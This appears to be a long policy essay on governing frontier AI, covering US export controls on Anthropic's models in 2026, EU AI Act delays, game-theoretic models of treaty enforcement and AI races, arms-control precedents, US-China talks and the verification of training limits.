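Officials can change what a licence requirement means without a vote in Congress, as they did for the H200 in January. A compute licence could be weakened in the same way if the law let the department set the criteria.

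A licensee may also be able to influence investigations. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, on November 23, 2026, weeks after the newspapers began covering the story.

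The government's 25% share creates a conflict of interest. On $2.4 billion of sales, the share would be $600 million, more than twice the $235 million budget that Congress was preparing for the bureau in January, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The bureau may not receive that money, but the government still has a reason to approve sales because it earns more with each approval. A flat application fee would avoid this conflict.

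According to the records, the office had cleared only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, and 8% of Alibaba's request. The public learned this only because a committee chair used a special power to release the files. A compute-licensing law could require the regulator to publish its decisions, perhaps after a delay to protect trade secrets.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

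Trump's June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models.

The two sides disagree about why the US government issued its directive to suspend access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises both accounts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set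 out in law.

Commerce acted on a shaky legal basis. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself.

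On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

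| Event in 2026 | Government that dislikes control | Government that prefers discretion |
|---|---|---|
| June order rules out mandatory licensing | Fits | Fits |
| Commerce restricts Anthropic's models by letter | Does not fit | Fits |
| Commerce lifts the controls after promises about future models | Fits in part | Fits |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Does not fit | Fits |
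| Trump rejects new AI laws in September | Fits | Fits |

Trump's statements also favour the second explanation. On September 14 he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). In November, days after his administration had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, he warned against rules that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

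More charitably, officials who dislike regulation may have believed they faced an emergency and used the only fast tool they had. This explains the letter fairly well but the settlement less well, because its terms covered future models as well as the flaw in Fable. Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation, since the Pentagon had already excluded the company and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But hostility would not explain the request to OpenAI.

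Discretion also suits a government that depends economically on the industry. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. The controls lasted 18 days. An official who imposes controls by letter can withdraw them as soon as investors become nervous, whereas a law with fixed criteria may force the government to keep a model off the market. This explanation suggests a test, since a government that prefers discretion should object less to broad emergency powers than to published standards and court review, while one that dislikes control itself should object to all of them.

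### Europe's resistance and what it postponed

European governments have also protected AI companies from regulation, including some that were still very small. In November 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha.

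Neither company mattered much to its country's economy, so the governments were protecting investment they hoped to get later. Lindblom's theory can accommodate this, but lobbying explains it at least as well. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

The resistance largely failed. Blocking the law required at least four member states representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three governments met the population threshold but needed a fourth state, and the European Parliament insisted on binding duties. The agreement of December 2023 kept documentation duties for general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Openly released models got some exemptions, which helped Mistral. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the case for protecting it as an independent European alternative.

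Pressure returned in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect that August. In November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026.

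| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU also gave systems already on the market a few extra months to start marking AI-generated content. But it did not postpone its main rules for frontier developers, although people often describe the change as a delay to the whole AI Act.

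This pattern fits structural power reasonably well. The high-risk rules apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers, which European governments depend on for jobs and growth. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, who invest mostly outside Europe. However, the Commission had a more practical reason for the delay, which was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Without them, even a willing company would have struggled to know what the law required.

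## Rival states and the division of gains

A government that adopts the testing law can't tax the foreigners who benefit from it. It can make a foreign developer take the same tests only if that developer wants to sell in its market, which is how the European Union reaches American companies. No higher authority can enforce an AI treaty between the United States and China. If either signed one and then broke it, only other countries could punish it.

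### Enforcement, distribution and relative gains

Suppose two states agree to limit the training of AI models, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. A state that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In any single year, a state does better by cheating whatever the other state does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

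Repetition can change that. Suppose each state will stop complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gets 5 for one year and 1 in every later year. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Cooperation holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. If cheating stays hidden for four years, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, and δ must be at least 0.84. There is a worse case. If cheating alone brings a chance w of a permanent advantage worth 5 a year, δ(1 − w) must be at least 0.5. Once w reaches 50%, no amount of patience is enough.

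States can also disagree about which agreement to sign. Suppose one inspection regime is worth 4 to the first state and 2 to the second, another is worth 2 and 4, and having none is worth 1 to each. Neither state would wreck a regime once it was running, because it would then get only 1. The political scientist Stephen Krasner described such disputes over radio frequencies, satellites and broadcasting in *Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. States often agreed that they needed common rules, then used their power to get the rules that suited them. As in Knight's example of the stronger group, a state that could get 3 without a deal would refuse the regime that gives it 2.

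States may also worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival. Joseph Grieco (1988) proposed that a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its rival's, and k measures how much the gap bothers it. If each state gets 1 without a regime, and a regime would give one state 2 and its rival 4, the first state values the regime at 2 − 2k. It prefers no regime if k is above 0.5, even though the regime would double its payoff. The state getting 4 could solve the problem by handing over 1, leaving both with 3, provided the payment didn't itself strengthen the recipient as a rival. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this worry weakens when many states are involved, since a state that falls behind one partner may gain on several others. The worry is close to its strongest when two states are far ahead of everyone else, as in AI.

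### Patience helps one problem and worsens another

James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they care a lot about the future, they have more to lose by cheating. But they also expect to live with the terms for a long time, so it makes sense to hold out for better ones.

In the inspection example, a state loses 1 by holding out for another year. If its rival gives way, the state gains 2 in every later year. The state should therefore hold out if it thinks the chance of its rival giving way this year is above (1 − δ)/(2δ).

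| Discount factor | Limit holds if cheating comes to light after one year | After four years | Hold out if the rival's yearly chance of giving way is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | No | 75% |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | 33% |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 6% |
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes | 3% |

Patient states could keep a treaty but may take years to sign it, much like the parties in the war of attrition over a federal law. Renegotiating every few years would lower the stakes of the first bargain, but it would also weaken the deterrent against cheating, because each side would have less future cooperation to lose.

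### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled an AI race with no agreement between the teams. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e, the "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

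Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It therefore prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts the risk to 40%.

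With μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival just behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when skill matters little and enmity is low.

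The model has one race and one winner, and precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested that a team may need some safety just to build a system that works, and that the model could include a government regulator. More importantly for treaties, the dangerous information in the model is about capabilities. The model leaves out the information an inspector provides by confirming that a rival has kept its precautions, so the result should not be used as an argument against inspections.

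### Three attempts at arms control

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, including uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

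The Baruch Plan faced all three obstacles. The veto dispute was about enforcement, and the order of steps determined who would be exposed while the plan was being carried out. Even if perfectly enforced, the plan would have left the Americans knowing how to build a bomb while the Soviets were still learning. Historians disagree about how much either government wanted a deal, so better terms might not have produced one.

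The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons without providing for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. American drug companies had similar worries. The officials may well have been right about detection, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a cheat can grow a new stock from a very small sample.

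The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has routine factory inspections, and the American chemical industry's trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The association had helped design the inspections, which let companies shield unrelated secrets. Few American chemical companies had any stake in the weapons. The convention also restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, so rejecting it would have cost American exporters money.

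| | Baruch Plan | Bioweapons protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets at risk | Soviet nuclear work and closed territory; American bomb designs | Biodefence research; drug companies' strains and methods | Factory processes, partly shielded |
| Main losers | Soviet Union, which had no bomb; later the United States, which would give up its own | Drug companies and defence laboratories | States that wanted the weapons |
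| What inspectors could check | Mines and large plants | Small, multi-purpose equipment | Stockpiles, large plants and known ingredients |
| Cost of staying out | No automatic one | No automatic one | Lost trade |

Industry support helped the chemical weapons treaty, but the treaty had also given industry reasons to support it. The timing also helped, because the Cold War had just ended and the United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, so even fairly strong inspections could not force a determined government to comply.

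### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither country has a general law on frontier AI. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Its existing rules mostly cover what AI shows the public.

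The US and Chinese governments have sent mixed signals about going further. On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, the same spokesperson said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards and mentioned a new official framework on AI risks (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Before meeting Xi Jinping that month, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). By November, Trump was saying that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes",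 but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

Their talks in 2026 have produced a little more than statements.

| Date | What they agreed or planned | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and whether the channel works yet |
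| November 10, New York speech | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release | When, and which methods |
| November 19, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |

The September entries come from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent described the testing exchange in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was operating, and he and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Neither government has explained how it would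 monitor compliance with the military agreement (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

An incident channel does not limit what a developer may train or release. It is relatively easy to agree on because a warning about an escaped AI agent can help both sides, while a limit on training gives each side a reason to cheat. But even a warning reveals something about the sender's systems, so a government might not report its worst incidents.

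States also disagree about where to negotiate, a choice that affects how the gains are divided. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, and its foreign ministry presents the talks with Washington as an addition (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, sees the proposed body as a rival to the British and American institutes that evaluate frontier models. That is a hawkish reading, but the choice of forum would matter even if everyone's motives were good. China would have many potential allies at the United Nations, while bilateral talks exclude other countries that would also suffer from a disaster.

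### Meta's month and Anthropic's treaty

Meta and Anthropic draw different conclusions from the rivalry. Zuckerberg warns in his essay that the United States could lose its lead through even a month's delay. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, the essay deals only with cooperation between American developers and their own government, and leaves open whether there should be any international cooperation. Anthropic wants to slow recursive self-improvement through a treaty with China modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missile launchers in 1972.

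In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, common limits among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps need not happen strictly in order. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The speed limit on AI self-improvement is at the third level. Amodei does not favour an immediate pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

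To the Chinese government, the proposed slowdown may look a lot like the Baruch Plan, with the leading country proposing a limit and keeping its advantage while the details are worked out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which wrote that the slowdown was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A newspaper's suspicion doesn't establish the government's negotiating position, and the government agreed to the dialogue about ten days later. Still, the complaint is predictable, because a limit that locks in an American lead would benefit the two sides unequally even if both complied perfectly.

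The obvious incentive for Washington to offer Beijing is access to advanced chips. It is also the worst one for anyone worried about relative gains, because the chips would help China catch up. Medical AI systems or help with defending computer networks might be easier for Washington to offer, though they would probably be worth less to Beijing.

The New Indian Express also summarises a two-country race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. If this is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents would do more for a treaty than another round of export controls. The controls could still gain time, and we can't tell from the model how Chinese leaders would react to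 such evidence.

Their reaction is somewhat uncertain. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, but he also called for mandatory incident reporting. The Free Press Journal reports that the panellists generally saw room for cooperation with Washington on safety. The panellists' position is closer to Google's or OpenAI's than to a rejection of all oversight.

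### How much delay would hand over the lead

Sacks fears that China would catch up while American models wait for approval. Whether it would depends on the size of the American lead, the length of each delay, and whether delays accumulate. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Chinese developers continued at full speed and every day of waiting were a day lost, the lead would be gone once the delays added up to its length.

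| Rule | Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Little or none | About 0% | About 0% |
| Trump's voluntary June order | Up to 30 days | 17% | 8% |
| Warner's Senate bill | At least 45 days | 25% | 13% |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 33–50% | 17–25% |

A month's delay would not erase a lead in this range. Audits would barely affect the lead, so competition with China is a weak reason to oppose an Illinois-style law.

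But a delay's effect on a lead depends on whether it recurs with each generation of models. A developer can keep training its next model during a pre-release review, so the review sets back its releases and shrinks the lead only once. Amodei's waiting period would stop a new model from helping to build its successor, so it could add two or three months to every generation. On the assumptions above, that would use up a six-month lead in two or three generations and a 12-month lead in four to six. He accepts this constraint, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

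Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one it wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and thinks development should stop. The gap makes sense if Anthropic fears, as with voluntary tests, that waiting longer on its own would delay only Anthropic.

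Zuckerberg's claim holds only if the lead is already down to about a month, delays will pile up, or a particular month will be decisive. The last possibility is the most serious, because a system that improves itself quickly might turn a short head start into a lasting one, the permanent advantage w in the enforcement example. That would make waiting riskier, but it would also make a mistake in that month more harmful, since an untested system would be improving itself just as quickly. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore be more worried than most people about loss of control.

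The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American progress. If they learn from published American models or train on those models' outputs, a practice called distillation, they do depend on it to some extent, and a delayed release delays them too. Some delays also protect the lead. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to secure the model against theft. Six weeks is about 15% of a nine-month lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the postponement makes up for the lost time once it cuts the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points.

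Measuring the American lead may not settle the dispute. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that they keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on a broad index of capabilities. One such reason is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Most top Chinese-born researchers in one group have also stayed in the United States. Of 100 at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

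Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead would be in and how long it would last, questions that come before any of these numbers. A slightly better model does not by itself win a war, which also takes factories, energy and allies. mtslive, in *America First*, notes that people sometimes describe China as far behind in one argument and about to overtake in another. If China is far behind, the United States could slow down alone for a while.

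Relative gains seem to explain more here than the size of the lead does. Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term) puts an enormous value on staying ahead. Bessent said the country must stay ahead and that American models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. An official who holds these views will find almost any delay unacceptable, however much a rule would reduce risk at home. It would help to ask opponents of a rule how large a lead would be enough for them to accept it, because an argument that depends on a specific figure can be tested against evidence.

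### What inspectors would have to see

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. SALT similarly limited launchers that satellites could count. A speed limit on AI self-improvement is harder to check, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor may look the same from the outside as one where it is answering customers' questions.

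Barnett sets out what a verified limit on training would involve. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and install systems to check that nobody was using them for a banned training run. They would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, or a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models, as the 10^26 threshold has. Estimates of efficiency gains range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

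The hardware part partly resembles the chemical treaty. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors could look for both. The research part is more like biology. Inspectors might interview scientists about their work, but a government could hide a classified programme or refuse to open a military data centre. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, there would be fewer scientists to interview. A country that promises to destroy a dangerous model also can't prove that it has kept no copy, so a limit would be much easier to verify before anyone trains such a model.

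*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is bleaker, arguing that every condition that helped control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is less favourable for AI. The working paper makes a good point about observability, because threats to retaliate are useless if nobody notices the cheating. But it also counts low barriers to entry among AI's problems, even though few factories make the chips. Its index of difficulty rates AI as orders of magnitude harder than nuclear weapons, but the index is a way to organise judgements and should not be taken as a measurement.

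The two countries can make some preparations without agreeing on limits. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that they should discuss how to moderate the pace of AI, without expecting a treaty. IFP, a think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying a future deal. Gong's suggestion at the Hong Kong forum was more basic, that they agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Neither country would give up much of its lead by doing this, and each would learn fairly quickly whether the other is willing to disclose an embarrassing failure.

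Developers might support a stricter regime if it benefited them, as the chemical treaty did. Members could, for example, buy chips from one another and accept one another's safety tests, while countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. Google already wants foreign governments to recognise American safety checks. Such a club would work only if both the United States and China joined, and the rules for joining would reopen the argument over how to divide the gains.
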